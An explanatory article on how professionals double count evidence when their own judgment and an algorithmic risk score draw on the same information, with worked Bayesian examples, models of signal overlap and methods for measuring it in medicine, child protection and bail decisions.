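# Double-counted evidence when algorithms advise doctors, child-protection workers and judges

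## What does it mean for an algorithm and a person to count the same evidence twice?

An algorithmic risk score is a number that software calculates from data about a person to estimate how likely some outcome is. Many doctors, child-protection workers and judges now receive such scores, which they usually weigh together with their own assessment before deciding. The score and the assessment are often based on the same X-ray, case file or criminal record. When they agree, a professional may mistake the agreement for confirmation from a second source and give one fact the weight of two, an error called double counting.

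In diagnosis, a radiologist might read a chest X-ray with a program's estimate of the chance of disease next to it. In child protection, the best-known case is Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screen calls about suspected abuse or neglect decide which ones the agency should investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a score from 1 to 20. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes the score as an estimate of the probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. Judges in Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey, Utah and many counties elsewhere receive the Public Safety Assessment when they decide on bail. It scores how likely an arrested person is to miss a court date, to be arrested again and to be arrested for a violent offense. Some courts also consult risk scores at sentencing.

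Institutions keep a person in charge partly on principle. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), which reports the first field experiment to put Public Safety Assessment scores before a judge, mentions human agency and accountability. They add a score because people are short of time and inconsistent. Allegheny's screeners make more than 80 decisions a day. Before the tool arrived they had to review a family's relevant records, but according to the department they could not efficiently read and make sense of them all. They sent almost half of the lowest-risk cases to investigation and turned away one in four of the highest-risk ones. (Risk here presumably means the tool's own score, worked out in retrospect, so these figures partly assume that the tool is right.)

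Pairing a professional with software also rests on the hope that the professional knows something the software does not. The combined value of two opinions depends on how much new information the second adds, and this can be calculated exactly with simple arithmetic.

### Odds, likelihood ratios and conditional independence

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 80% is odds of 4, and a probability of 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999. A likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the condition is present than if it is absent. A blood test that comes back positive in 72% of men with prostate cancer and in 7% of men without it has a likelihood ratio of 0.72/0.07, or about 10.3. Bayes' rule then takes one multiplication:

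odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Habibzadeh (2025), in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, applies this test to two patients. If an 80-year-old man has an 80% chance of cancer before the test, a positive result raises his odds from 4 to 41.2, a probability of 98%. For a 25-year-old whose chance was 0.5%, the probability after the same result is still below 5%.

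With two pieces of evidence it is tempting to multiply by both likelihood ratios. That is correct only if the two are conditionally independent, meaning that once the truth about the case is fixed, knowing one tells nothing about the other. In symbols, for evidence A and B and a condition C:

P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)

and the same must hold when C is absent.

Salinas and Stanford (2024), in *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes*, explain the idea with a woman named Carol and her dog. Carol is at home 60% of the time after six in the evening and 20% of the time before. The dog barks with a probability of 10% when she is in and 60% when she is out, whatever the hour. The dog is quieter in the evening only because Carol is more often at home then. Once a neighbour knows whether Carol is in, knowing the hour doesn't help predict whether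 the dog will bark. A neighbour who doesn't know, but hears silence after six, can therefore multiply the likelihood ratios of the two clues, which are 2.25 each. Together, the clues raise the probability that Carol is home from 40% to 77%.

A good radiologist and a good program will often agree because both are usually right about who has the disease. Their agreement suggests a problem only if it is more frequent than their accuracy alone would produce, measured separately among the sick and the healthy.

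Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, call conditional independence a strong assumption. It is also convenient, because researchers have often studied each test only in isolation and have no data on how the results are related. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models a procedure in which a person and an AI system each judge a case and a second person breaks any tie. It makes the same assumption for simplicity, treating all of these decisions as independent.

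### Two flags on one patient

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses an example to show how much the probability of a disease can depend on whether a doctor and an AI program provide independent evidence. The disease affects 0.1% of people. The doctor and the program each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of the people who do not, so either flag has a likelihood ratio of 70. One flag raises the odds of disease from 1/999 to 70/999, a probability of 6.5%. Two conditionally independent flags raise the odds to 4,900/999, a probability of 83.1%. Many doctors would presumably begin treatment at the higher probability but not at the lower one.

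Now suppose the program flags exactly the patients the doctor flags. Once the doctor has flagged a patient, the program will too, whether or not the patient is ill. The program's flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability of illness stays at 6.5%.

Real pairs will mostly fall between these extremes. Suppose that, among patients the doctor has flagged, the program also flags 85% of those who are sick and 50% of those who are healthy. The second flag then has a likelihood ratio of 0.85/0.50, or 1.7, and the probability rises only to about 10.6%. This overlap would not show in the program's own accuracy figures. The program could still catch 70% of all cases with 1% false alarms, provided that it flags 35% of the sick patients whom the doctor missed and about 0.5% of the healthy ones whom the doctor cleared. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes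 this pattern as positive dependence, in which the second test is more sensitive among people who were positive on the first than among the rest.

The same figures as head counts, for a million people of whom 1,000 are ill:

| How the program's flag relates to the doctor's | Ill, with both flags | Healthy, with both flags | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionally independent | 490 | about 100 | 83.1% |
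| Follows it in 85% of true cases and 50% of false alarms | 595 | 4,995 | 10.6% |
| Always repeats it | 700 | 9,990 | 6.5% |

A double flag loses value entirely because the doctor and the program tend to raise false alarms about the same healthy patients. If the program agreed with the doctor on 85% of true cases but its false alarms were independent of the doctor's, two flags would mean a probability of disease of about 86%, slightly more than under full independence. Flagging the same sick patients doesn't weaken a double flag, though the program then catches fewer of the patients whom the doctor misses.

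In the middle case, a doctor who assumes the two flags are independent arrives at a probability of 83.1%, when the correct figure is 10.6%. Ignoring the second flag would give 6.5%, which is too low but much closer. *Honey authenticity*, which concerns forensic reports on whether honey is genuine, describes including the likelihood ratio of only one finding as a conservative approach when findings are strongly correlated.

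### Four routes to overlap

A signal is the information a person or an algorithm has, summed up as a judgment or a score. Signal overlap is the part of the algorithm's information that the human already has. Researchers express it as a share called the overlap coefficient, which ranges from 0 (all of the algorithm's information is new to the human) to 1 (the human already has all of it). Overlap can arise in at least four ways.

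**Both use the same raw material.** When a radiologist and a program analyse the same X-ray, any misleading feature, such as a harmless shadow that resembles a tumour, can cause both to err.

**The tool summarises records that the human can read.** This is the usual situation in child protection and the courts. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) calls the score a "standardized summary of available data". *About the Public Safety Assessment*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (APPR), which helps courts to use that assessment, describes the inputs as "the same information judges normally consider". Six of the nine factors in APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) are past convictions, missed court dates or a past sentence to incarceration. How much of such a summary is redundant depends on how much of the file the professional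 has read. A screener who has just read a family's history learns much less from the score than one who had no time to read it.

**The tool's inputs record the human's own earlier actions.** Hospital data show what clinicians ordered, and clinicians order things because they suspect something. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) trained models on 42.9 million admissions using only administrative data generated by clinicians' actions. Given the charges from the first day in hospital, the models predicted deaths, long stays and readmissions about as well as published models built on full electronic records. A high score from such a model may therefore reflect the doctor's own worry.

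**The tool and the human learned from the same past decisions.** This can happen even when they use different facts about the current case. Developers built the first Allegheny model from nearly 77,000 referrals made between 2010 and 2014. That version predicted both repeat referrals and removals from home, while later versions predict only removals. Court-ordered removals result from decisions by earlier caseworkers and judges, and today's screeners learned their job in the same system. If that system overestimated the danger in some kind of family, the score and the screener's judgment may both reflect the mistake, so their agreement is no evidence that the estimate is right.

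None of these routes makes the second signal worthless, because two signals can share an input without being redundant. A radiologist may misread an X-ray because she is tired, while a program may misread it because it handles images from one make of scanner badly. To the extent that their errors are unrelated, each reading corrects some of the other's. Amin and colleagues offer the same-X-ray case as an example of an AI signal with almost no value to an expert, but that follows only if the expert already gets from the image nearly everything that the program does. In their own model, the overlap is in cues, which are small separate pieces of evidence, and one image can hold many cues.

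Repeating a test can add a lot of evidence or none, depending on whether the errors are independent. Salinas and Stanford consider a test that catches 67% of cases, gives 9% false alarms and looks for a disease that about 1.5% of people have. After one positive result, the probability that the patient has the disease is roughly 10%. After positive results on four samples from the same patient, it is roughly 98% if the errors are conditionally independent. But if something in the patient's blood sets off a false alarm every time, the last three results add nothing. A second reading of an X-ray adds less evidence than a new sample because it uses the same picture. The readers' errors can be independent, but any defect in the picture affects every reading.

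### Double counting is not overreliance

Double counting comes from correlation neglect, which means treating overlapping signals as if they were independent. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, compare it to reading several newspapers that all draw on the same press agency. A reader who counts four such articles as four independent sources makes this mistake even without trusting any one newspaper too much. Overreliance, by contrast, means giving a source too much weight, whether or not it overlaps with others. When the source is an algorithm, overreliance is usually called automation bias, and giving the algorithm too little weight is called automation neglect.

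Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, give each error its own parameter. They take logarithms, which turns multiplying likelihood ratios into addition, and describe a decision as a weighted sum of the person's evidence and the AI system's. Awareness, from 0 to 1, is how much of the true overlap the person perceives. Trust scales the AI system's part of the sum. A value of 1 leaves that part unchanged, lower values represent undertrust, and higher values represent overtrust.

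In the example of the two flags, a doctor who perceives no overlap but gives the program half weight on a logarithmic scale multiplies the odds by the square root of 70, about 8.4, instead of by 70, and arrives at a probability of 37%. The same distrust of the program makes her far too cautious if its flag was independent of hers, since the right answer was 83.1%, but far too confident if it merely repeated hers, since the right answer was 6.5%. Overreliance can also occur with no overlap. A doctor who gives an independent program a likelihood ratio of 700 instead of 70 will arrive at 98%. Advice to trust the tool less would help this second doctor, but it would make the first doctor's estimate worse if the program's flag was independent of hers.

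### Private information, overrides and selective labels

Private information is evidence that the human has and the algorithm lacks. For a doctor, it may be the patient's history or how the patient looks in the consulting room. APPR notes that judges typically know more about the facts of the case and the strength of the evidence, and may hear from both sides and from victims. For call screeners, it is mainly the current allegation. The Allegheny department summarises a 2022 study in which Anna Kawakami and colleagues interviewed and observed screeners. They found that screeners built a causal story from the details of the report and used it to decide whether to rely on the score.

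An override is a human decision that departs from what the score or its recommendation indicates. Overrides are common. In Allegheny, where a high score made investigation the default, staff followed that default in 61% of the flagged referrals between December 2016 and November 2018. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analyse a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised whether the judge saw a bail recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in about a quarter of the cases where the judge saw it and in 30% of the cases where the judge did not. An override alone doesn't show why the professional disagreed. They may have had private information, weighed the same facts differently, or realised that the score only repeated what they had already taken into account.

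Telling these explanations apart requires data on outcomes, and many outcomes are missing because of the decision itself. This is called the selective labels problem, a term that D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, credits to a 2017 paper by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues. Ben-Michael and colleagues point out that when a judge imposes cash bail, nobody can observe whether that person would have committed a new crime if released without it. D'Amour met the problem while advising a microlending company. There were repayment data for the loans that officers had approved but none for those they had refused and the software would have granted, so nobody could check whether the software was right about those loans. An analyst could not safely fill the gap with data from similar-looking applicants, because the officers may have acted on "intangibles"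 that no one wrote down.

Double counting is hard to detect because of selective labels, which arise when a decision affects which outcomes researchers can observe. A judge and a risk score are conditionally independent if their assessments are unrelated among people with the same true outcome. To test whether the two share false alarms, a researcher has to know which alarms were false. But the people flagged by both are the least likely to be released without conditions, so researchers often can't observe what they would have done if they had been.

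## When does overlapping advice make a decision worse?

Advice that overlaps with what a professional already knows usually also contains something new. Counting the repeated part twice makes the decision worse only if the resulting error outweighs the gain from the new part. Amin and colleagues built a model to find out when that happens, comparing the human alone, the AI system alone and the human with the AI's advice.

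### A pool of cues

The person in the model estimates a number, such as the severity of a patient's illness, and her loss is the average squared error of her estimate. The quality of any piece of information is its precision, 1 divided by the variance of its error. Before she looks at the case, she has a rough estimate from general knowledge, with precision τ0.

All further evidence comes in cues, each of which is the true number plus a random error unrelated to the errors of the other cues. The human and the AI each average the cues they have. The precision of each average (τH for the human, τA for the AI) is proportional to the number of cues in it, so a more capable AI is one with more cues. The overlap coefficient λ is the share of the AI's cues that the human also has.

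Amin and colleagues plot one case with τ0 = τH = 1 and λ = 0.67. Suppose that each cue has a precision of 0.01. The human then has 100 cues, and her general knowledge is worth another 100. The precisions of independent pieces of information add up, and her loss is 1 divided by the total precision, so on her own it is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.500. An AI with a precision of 0.5 has 50 cues. The human already has about 33 of them, and the other 17 are new to her.

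### What is the advice worth if she uses it correctly?

The marginal value of the advice is how much it would lower her loss if she combined it correctly with her own information. Amin and colleagues prove that the benefit she actually gets is

benefit = marginal value − penalty for misuse

The penalty measures how far her decisions are, on average, from the best ones she could have made with the same information. The equation holds for squared error and for the logarithmic loss that statisticians use to score probabilities. If the benefit is negative, she would have done better without the AI.

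If a person knows how accurate both sources are and how much they overlap, the marginal value of advice can't be negative, because she can give useless advice a weight of zero. The advice may still mislead her in a particular case, but it won't hurt her on average. In the example, using the advice correctly lowers her loss from 0.500 to 0.483, a marginal value of 0.017. The gain is small partly because the AI reports only its average, so she can't separate the 17 new cues from the 33 old ones. The information she can extract is worth only about 7 cues.

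Advice helps a person who uses it correctly more when the AI is more capable, and less when the overlap is larger or she is more expert. The AI's accuracy on its own can be a poor guide to how much it improves her decisions. Amin and colleagues construct an extreme case in which the AI reports the opposite of the truth almost half the time. Its reports are nearly useless on their own, but they are valuable to a person who can tell which ones are probably wrong, even if she knows nothing else about the case.

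Few professionals know exactly how accurate a tool is on their own cases. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) analyse a person who knows how the AI's judgments compare with hers but not how closely they track the truth. She can still avoid a loss by ignoring the AI. To be sure of a gain, she needs to know that the AI's signal has at least some minimum correlation with the truth and, normally, that its errors are not positively correlated with hers. Shared cues make errors positively correlated. If that correlation is small, she can still be sure of a gain, but only if the AI is good enough or her own judgment noisy enough to make up for it. Byun and Wilder found that the errors in human and language-model forecasts were positively correlated. Telling the models to focus on factors that others may have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently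 remove it.

People can also waste valuable advice. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) measures how much of the useful information in a task involving faces ended up in people's decisions. The AI's predictions carried about 65% of the possible value, and unaided human decisions carried about 15%. When people saw the AI's predictions, their decisions carried 30%, less than half as much as the predictions themselves. These figures don't show whether people double counted or gave the AI too little weight.

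### What does ignoring the overlap cost?

Amin and colleagues next suppose that the human makes exactly one mistake. She knows how precise her general knowledge, her own cues and the AI's average are, and she weights each by its precision. But she believes that the AI's errors are independent of hers. Her loss is then

loss = 1/T + 2λτA/T², where T = τ0 + τH + τA

The first term is the loss she would have if all of the AI's cues were new to her, and the second is the extra loss from overlap. With the AI of precision 0.5, T is 2.5 and her loss is 0.400 + 0.107 = 0.507. She does slightly worse than she would alone, because the penalty for misuse (0.024) is larger than the marginal value (0.017).

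The damage comes from the 33 shared cues, which get double weight. Doubling a cue's weight quadruples its contribution to the squared error. When the AI has only a few cues, doubling the weight of one old cue raises her loss about as much as one new cue lowers it, roughly 0.0025 in this example. A weak AI therefore helps if more than half of its cues are new to her and hurts if fewer are, which is why the cut-off is at λ = 1/2.

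Below that cut-off, an AI of any capability improves on the human alone. Above it, the AI helps only if

τA > (2λ − 1)(τ0 + τH)

In the example, this means a precision above 0.68. A stronger AI can help despite the same overlap. Each additional cue that gets double weight does less harm than the one before, because the weights become more even again as more of her cues are doubled.

The losses for three AI systems, all with λ = 0.67:

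| AI's precision | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI, ignoring overlap | Human with AI, allowing for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.507 | 0.483 |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.488 | 0.462 |
| 1.3 | 0.500 | 0.435 | 0.463 | 0.427 |

At 0.9 the human who ignores the overlap still does better with the AI than either does alone, which is complementarity. At 1.3 she does worse than the AI alone. The switch comes at

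τA = [τH − 2λτ0 + √((τH − 2λτ0)² + 8λτH(τ0 + τH))] / 4λ

or about 1.10 in this example. As overlap grows, the AI needs more precision to help her and less to beat her, so the range in which the pair does best shrinks from both ends. It disappears when λ reaches 1/2 + τH/(2(τ0 + τH)), which is 0.75 here. With more overlap than that, the human should decide alone until the AI becomes more precise than she is, and the AI should decide alone from then on. A human who allows for the overlap does better with the AI than the AI does alone, even at 1.3.

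Overlapping advice does only modest harm in this model. By the loss formula, advice can never raise her loss by more than an eighth, even if the overlap is complete, and in the example it raises it by at most about 2%. The error was much larger for the rare disease, where two overlapping flags led a doctor to a probability of 83.1% instead of 10.6%. The model shows less harm because squared error depends on her estimate and not on how sure she is of it. With the AI of precision 0.5, she believes that her average squared error is 0.400 when it is really 0.507, but this doesn't add to her loss. Such overconfidence can do a lot of harm when the decision is whether a probability is high enough to justify treatment, an investigation or detention.

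### Does a better AI always end up deciding alone?

Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is "ultimately unavoidable" if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. Their model limits this claim. The AI can't share more cues with the human than she has, so λ can be at most τH/τA. With λ fixed at 0.67, the AI's precision can't exceed 1.49, at which point its 149 cues include all 100 of hers. The switch to the AI alone comes before that limit, at a precision of 1.10, when the AI already has about 74 of her 100 cues.

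Rearranging the condition for the switch gives a more general result. The AI alone beats the human who ignores overlap only if the share of her cues that it also has is greater than

½ × (1 + τH/(τ0 + τA))

In this model, the AI alone never overtakes a professional if most of her evidence is private information that it cannot obtain, however many other cues it collects. She can still be worth consulting even if she keeps double counting. Automation is therefore unavoidable only where the AI can obtain more than half of the professional's evidence. Such access seems plausible for a radiologist who reads an image with no patient history, and less so for a judge who hears from both sides.

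### What if she also gives the AI too little weight?

A person who ignores overlap may also distrust the AI, and the two errors can partly cancel. Kong and the same five colleagues analyse this in a version of the model for yes/no decisions in which both answers are equally likely at the outset. In this version, a weak AI does harm only if λ is above 1 − β/2, where β is the trust weight on the AI's evidence. The cut-off of 1/2 therefore applies only to someone who gives the AI full weight (β = 1).

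Their formulas give the following results for a person who ignores overlap entirely. The last two columns assume λ = 0.67 and show the AI's capability as a multiple of the human's.

| Trust weight β | Overlap above which a weak AI does harm | AI helps above | AI alone is best above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 1.36 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 1.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | any capability | 1.22 |
| 0.285 | 0.86 | any capability | 1.15 |

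Distrusting the AI protects her when it is weak and repetitive, but makes her waste more of what a strong AI offers, so the AI overtakes her sooner. If the AI is half as capable as she is and λ is 0.67, giving its advice a weight of about 0.5 fully cancels the effect of ignoring the overlap. If it is 1.3 times as capable, she would need a weight of about 2.6, because she should then rely mainly on the AI. If the two are equally capable, full trust is right because both sources deserve the same weight. Ignoring the overlap then does not make her decisions worse, because it makes her too confident without changing which answer she prefers.

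That last result depends on the two answers being equally likely at the start. When one is much rarer, as with most diseases and with the removal of a child from home, false confidence can change her decision. Kong and colleagues prove that, compared with even odds, uneven starting odds can add to the cases in which ignoring overlap makes the assisted human no better than the human alone, or no better than the AI alone, but can never remove any.

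The weight of 0.285 in the table is an estimate for 315 online workers who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning with help from one of two language models released in 2024. The workers were right 61% of the time alone and 82% with help. Those paired with the stronger model, GPT-4o, reached 85%, while the model alone reached 88%. The weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b, scored 79% alone, and workers who used it scored about the same. When a worker and GPT-4o disagreed, the worker adopted the model's answer 70% of the time. A simulated rule that adopted it 92% of the time would have raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, so these workers lost accuracy by trusting the strong model too little. With the weaker model, the same kind of rule would have lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, probably because workers could read the model's reasoning and reject bad answers,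 while the rule had only measures of confidence and average accuracy.

### How realistic are the assumptions?

Both versions of the model assume that evidence consists of many small cues with normally distributed errors. Some cues can be more informative than others, in which case λ becomes the share of the AI's precision that comes from shared cues, and one important shared fact can count for more than many minor ones. But Kong and colleagues note that the results hold only approximately if there are few cues or if some have extreme values, such as a single shadow on an X-ray that misleads both the radiologist and the program.

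In the models, errors in different cues are also unrelated, so the human and the AI can make the same mistake only by using the same cue. This leaves out overlap that arises because both learned from the same biased past decisions, which can exist even when counting shared cues gives λ = 0.

Ignoring overlap entirely is an extreme case, and experiments would have to test whether people do this. Kong and colleagues show that partial awareness of overlap reduces double counting, and that behaviour changes gradually between full neglect and correct use.

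The claim that λ stays stable as AI improves has weaker support. Amin and colleagues derive it by assuming that each new generation of AI draws its cues at random from a fixed pool. If the human already has 60% of that pool, she will have about 60% of any large random sample from it. Developers of risk scores instead pick particular fields from a case file or criminal record, often the same ones that professionals consult. Amin and colleagues accept that λ will change if the AI gains access to new kinds of data or if people change what they look at. A screener who stops reading the file because she has a score reduces the overlap, but also has less evidence of her own.

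Amin and colleagues have estimated λ only for the online workers, and they leave measuring it in real workplaces to future work. One method gives 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama-3.1-8b, and another gives 0.48 and 0.37. All four estimates are below the cut-off of 1/2, but the two methods rank the models' overlap with the workers in opposite orders. Doctors, child-protection workers and judges often work from the same image or file as the tool and may overlap with it much more.

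## How can overlap be measured in practice?

To measure overlap, an agency needs three records for each of many cases: the professional's judgment made without the score, the score itself, and what turned out to be true. It cannot work out the overlap from overall accuracy figures for its staff and the software alone.

### Why are two accuracy figures not enough?

Suppose that 60 of 150 patients have a disease. A doctor puts the chance of disease at 60% for 50 of the patients and at 30% for the other 100. A program also gives 60% to 50 patients and 30% to 100, though not necessarily to the same patients. Both are calibrated, meaning that 60% of the patients given a 60% chance are ill, as are 30% of those given a 30% chance. If each classifies a patient as ill whenever the chance is above 50%, each classifies 100 of the 150 correctly.

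These facts fit a program that gives every patient the same number as the doctor and therefore adds nothing. They also fit the following pattern:

| Doctor's estimate | Program's estimate | Patients | Ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 30 | 30 |
| 30% | 60% | 30 | 30 |
| 60% | 60% | 20 | 0 |
| 30% | 30% | 70 | 0 |

Anyone who knew this table could diagnose all 150 patients correctly by calling a patient ill whenever the doctor and the program disagree. Without it, someone who averaged the two estimates would be right about 70 patients, far fewer than the doctor or the program alone.

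The example is contrived, but Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that almost every way of combining two opinions can fail like this. Their theorem covers yes/no outcomes where each party gives calibrated probabilities and a fixed, non-random rule turns those probabilities into a yes or a no. Every error counts equally, and whoever chooses the rule has no data on how the parties' predictions and the outcomes occur together. Under these conditions, a rule that never does worse than the least accurate party must always follow the same party, except when another party is completely certain. The exception exists because a calibrated party who gives 0% or 100% is always right, whereas one who gives 95% may be badly wrong when the other party disagrees.

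The theorem describes the worst case and doesn't imply that combining opinions usually fails. According to Peng and colleagues, guarantees are possible with independent predictions or with data on how the predictions and outcomes occur together. A professional and a score that draw on the same file are unlikely to be independent, so the agency needs the data.

An agency also can't estimate what a program adds from how useful it is alone. In the table, the program alone is right about 10 more patients than someone who calls everyone healthy, but it could add 50 correct diagnoses to the doctor's total. Amin and colleagues prove that the ratio of a signal's marginal value to its value alone can be any number from zero upwards.

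### Why must the judgment come before the score?

A judgment made after seeing the score may already reflect it, which can make the overlap look larger than it is. If a call screener had none of the same information as the tool but copied its score, her recorded judgments would match the score perfectly. An analyst would conclude that the score was entirely redundant, even though all of its information was new to her. The error would be smaller if she moved her judgment only part of the way towards the score.

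The most direct method is to record people's judgment before they see the algorithm's advice. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) draws on seven clinical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw advice from a real or simulated AI system and then made a final decision. Such studies can be small. In one, seven orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures in 12 X-rays. An agency can also calculate scores for cases that its staff decided before it adopted the tool, or withhold the score at random, as the Dane County bail trial did. Old cases are inexpensive to use, but staff may have worked differently then.

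The algorithm's output must also be independent of the professional's answer. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) counts how many of a clinician's diagnoses and proposed next steps a language model repeated, with and without access to the clinician's reasoning. The difference is the overlap that exposure created, and it varied from case to case. That study and the seven clinical ones are among the 2026 studies that come closest to measuring overlap in professional practice, but none estimates λ from a tool in daily use.

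### What do the judgment and the score each add to a prediction?

With unaided judgments, scores and outcomes in hand, the simplest method is a regression. The analyst fits a formula such as

log odds of the outcome = a + b × judgment + c × score

and checks how well it predicts cases that were not part of the fitting. If it does barely better than a formula with the judgment alone, the score adds little to what the professional has already expressed. If it does barely better than a formula with the score alone, the professional's judgment adds little to the score. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues have fitted a more elaborate model of this kind to radiologists' readings.

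The result depends on the form of the regression. In the example of the 150 patients, a regression that gives each opinion one fixed weight would still be right about only 70 of them. To be right about more, it would need an extra term for whether the two opinions agree.

Crude records are probably a more common problem. If the file contains only "investigate" or "do not investigate", the analyst can't tell how worried the screener was. The score will then seem to add information that the screener already had, and the analyst will underestimate the overlap. A rating of her concern from 1 to 20, recorded before she saw the tool's score, would lose much less of this information.

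### Do professionals know something that the algorithm doesn't?

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a test for private information. It asks whether professionals can tell apart cases that look the same to the algorithm:

1. Pair up cases whose inputs to the algorithm are identical, or as similar as possible.
2. Count the errors in the professionals' real decisions.
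3. Toss a coin for each pair, swap the two decisions if it lands heads, and count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times, and work out how often the shuffled decisions had fewer errors than the real ones, breaking ties at random.

Professionals who use only the algorithm's inputs have no basis for deciding differently in two cases where those inputs are identical. Any difference between the two decisions is then noise, and swapping the decisions should reduce errors as often as it increases them. If the real decisions produce fewer errors than nearly all the sets made by randomly swapping decisions within such pairs, the professionals must be using other information.

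The researchers applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to one of three hospitals with bleeding in the gut. Doctors had to decide whom to admit. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a standard measure of risk, uses nine facts about each patient, including blood tests, pulse and blood pressure. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient then needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as wrong if the patient died or was readmitted within 30 days.

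By this standard, the doctors were right 55% of the time. They admitted 86% of patients, though only about 42% had one of these outcomes, and they missed about 1% of those who did. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and missed 2%. A cut-off of 7 would have raised accuracy to 79% but missed 27%.

The doctors seem to have used information that the score lacked, although a comparison of accuracy might suggest they had nothing to add. In 44 of 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, both the decisions and the outcomes differed, so swapping the two decisions would change the number of errors. In 42 of those 44 pairs, the doctor had admitted the right patient and discharged the other. Chance alone would produce such a result less than once in 1,000 times. The doctors may, for example, have asked whether patients took blood thinners, which the score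 leaves out.

This is strong evidence that the doctors had some private information, but it doesn't show how much they had, or how much of the score's information they already knew. To measure the latter, an analyst could reverse the test by pairing cases that the professional judged alike and swapping their scores.

Exact pairs are also hard to find when an algorithm has many inputs. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) used 569,265 bail cases. Reducing every recorded fact to a yes or a no would still have left 134,062 different combinations, averaging about four cases each. An analyst who uses similar pairs instead has to assume that professionals treat nearly identical cases in nearly the same way.

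To get round this problem, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, used larger groups. They chose a class of simple algorithms, decision trees with at most three levels, and sorted the patients with gut bleeding so that none of these algorithms could predict much within any group. This merged 669 sets of patients with identical inputs into seven groups. The doctors' decisions still helped to predict outcomes within these groups, but adding them to the prediction lowered the average squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could be due to chance.

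The doctors' contribution was largest in one of the seven groups. If doctors had decided only for that group, and an algorithm had made the same decision for everyone in each of the other six, the hospitals would have admitted 54% of the patients who didn't need to be there, instead of 77%. However, they would have missed 2.6% of the patients who did need to be there, and guidelines allow at most 1%.

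### How much is the score worth to someone who already has a judgment?

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* provides a way to estimate marginal value from data:

value of the score given the judgment = R(judgment and score) − R(judgment)

Here R is the average payoff to an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each combination of signals and outcome occurs. The analyst trains one program to predict the outcome from the judgment alone and another to predict it from the judgment and the score. The analyst then finds the best decision for each case under each prediction and averages the difference in payoff across cases. The programs can pick up patterns that a simple regression would miss, and the analyst can set the payoffs to treat a missed illness as worse than a false alarm. But the method needs a lot of data and an agreed set of payoffs.

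The researchers tried it on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, using blood tests to establish which patients had heart trouble. They compared radiologists' written reports with five image-reading models on 12,229 X-rays. Each model provided information that the reports lacked, worth at least 20% of the total value of the reports and all the models combined. The reports also contained information that each model lacked.

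The 20% figure may exaggerate what the radiologists missed. Software reduced each report to "positive", "negative" or "uncertain", so any finer detail in the text counted as missing. The estimates also depend on the prediction program. Estimates of the value of the information in the X-rays ranged from 0.076 to 0.108 across three programs. The value of a score given a judgment is the difference between two estimates of this kind, so an error of that size could hide it.

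A high marginal value doesn't guarantee that people will benefit. In an experiment by the same researchers, 421 people guessed house prices before and after seeing a prediction from one of two AI systems. The systems were about equally accurate, but one used two extra facts that participants couldn't interpret, which gave it nearly twice the marginal value by one measure and more than twice by another. When the predictions came without an explanation, the system with the extra facts reduced people's errors by 6.0 percentage points and the other reduced them by 6.3. The system with the extra facts did better only when the screen highlighted where its predictions added information (6.9 points against 5.3).

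### Can an agency just compare lists of inputs?

An agency can compare the algorithm's inputs with what its staff normally read, which takes little effort and requires no data on outcomes. The comparison shows which facts someone might count twice, such as a past conviction that is used to calculate the score and also appears in the judge's file. But it doesn't show how much each fact affects the score, or whether the professional read it.

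Two parties can also get different information from the same input. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) compared three radiologists with eight programs that looked for a collapsed lung in 500 X-rays. The radiologists saw only the X-rays and, on average, performed about as well as the programs. All eight programs answered "collapsed" for 148 of the images, but the radiologists could still partly tell which of these patients had a collapsed lung. They reported a collapse in 73% to 93% of the patients who had one and in 52% to 81% of those who did not.

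This information was useful but limited. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung, so the programs were correct for 72% of the group. The three radiologists were correct for 72%, 66% and 72%. Five other radiologists had decided the correct answers by vote, so any habit that radiologists share would have favoured the three.

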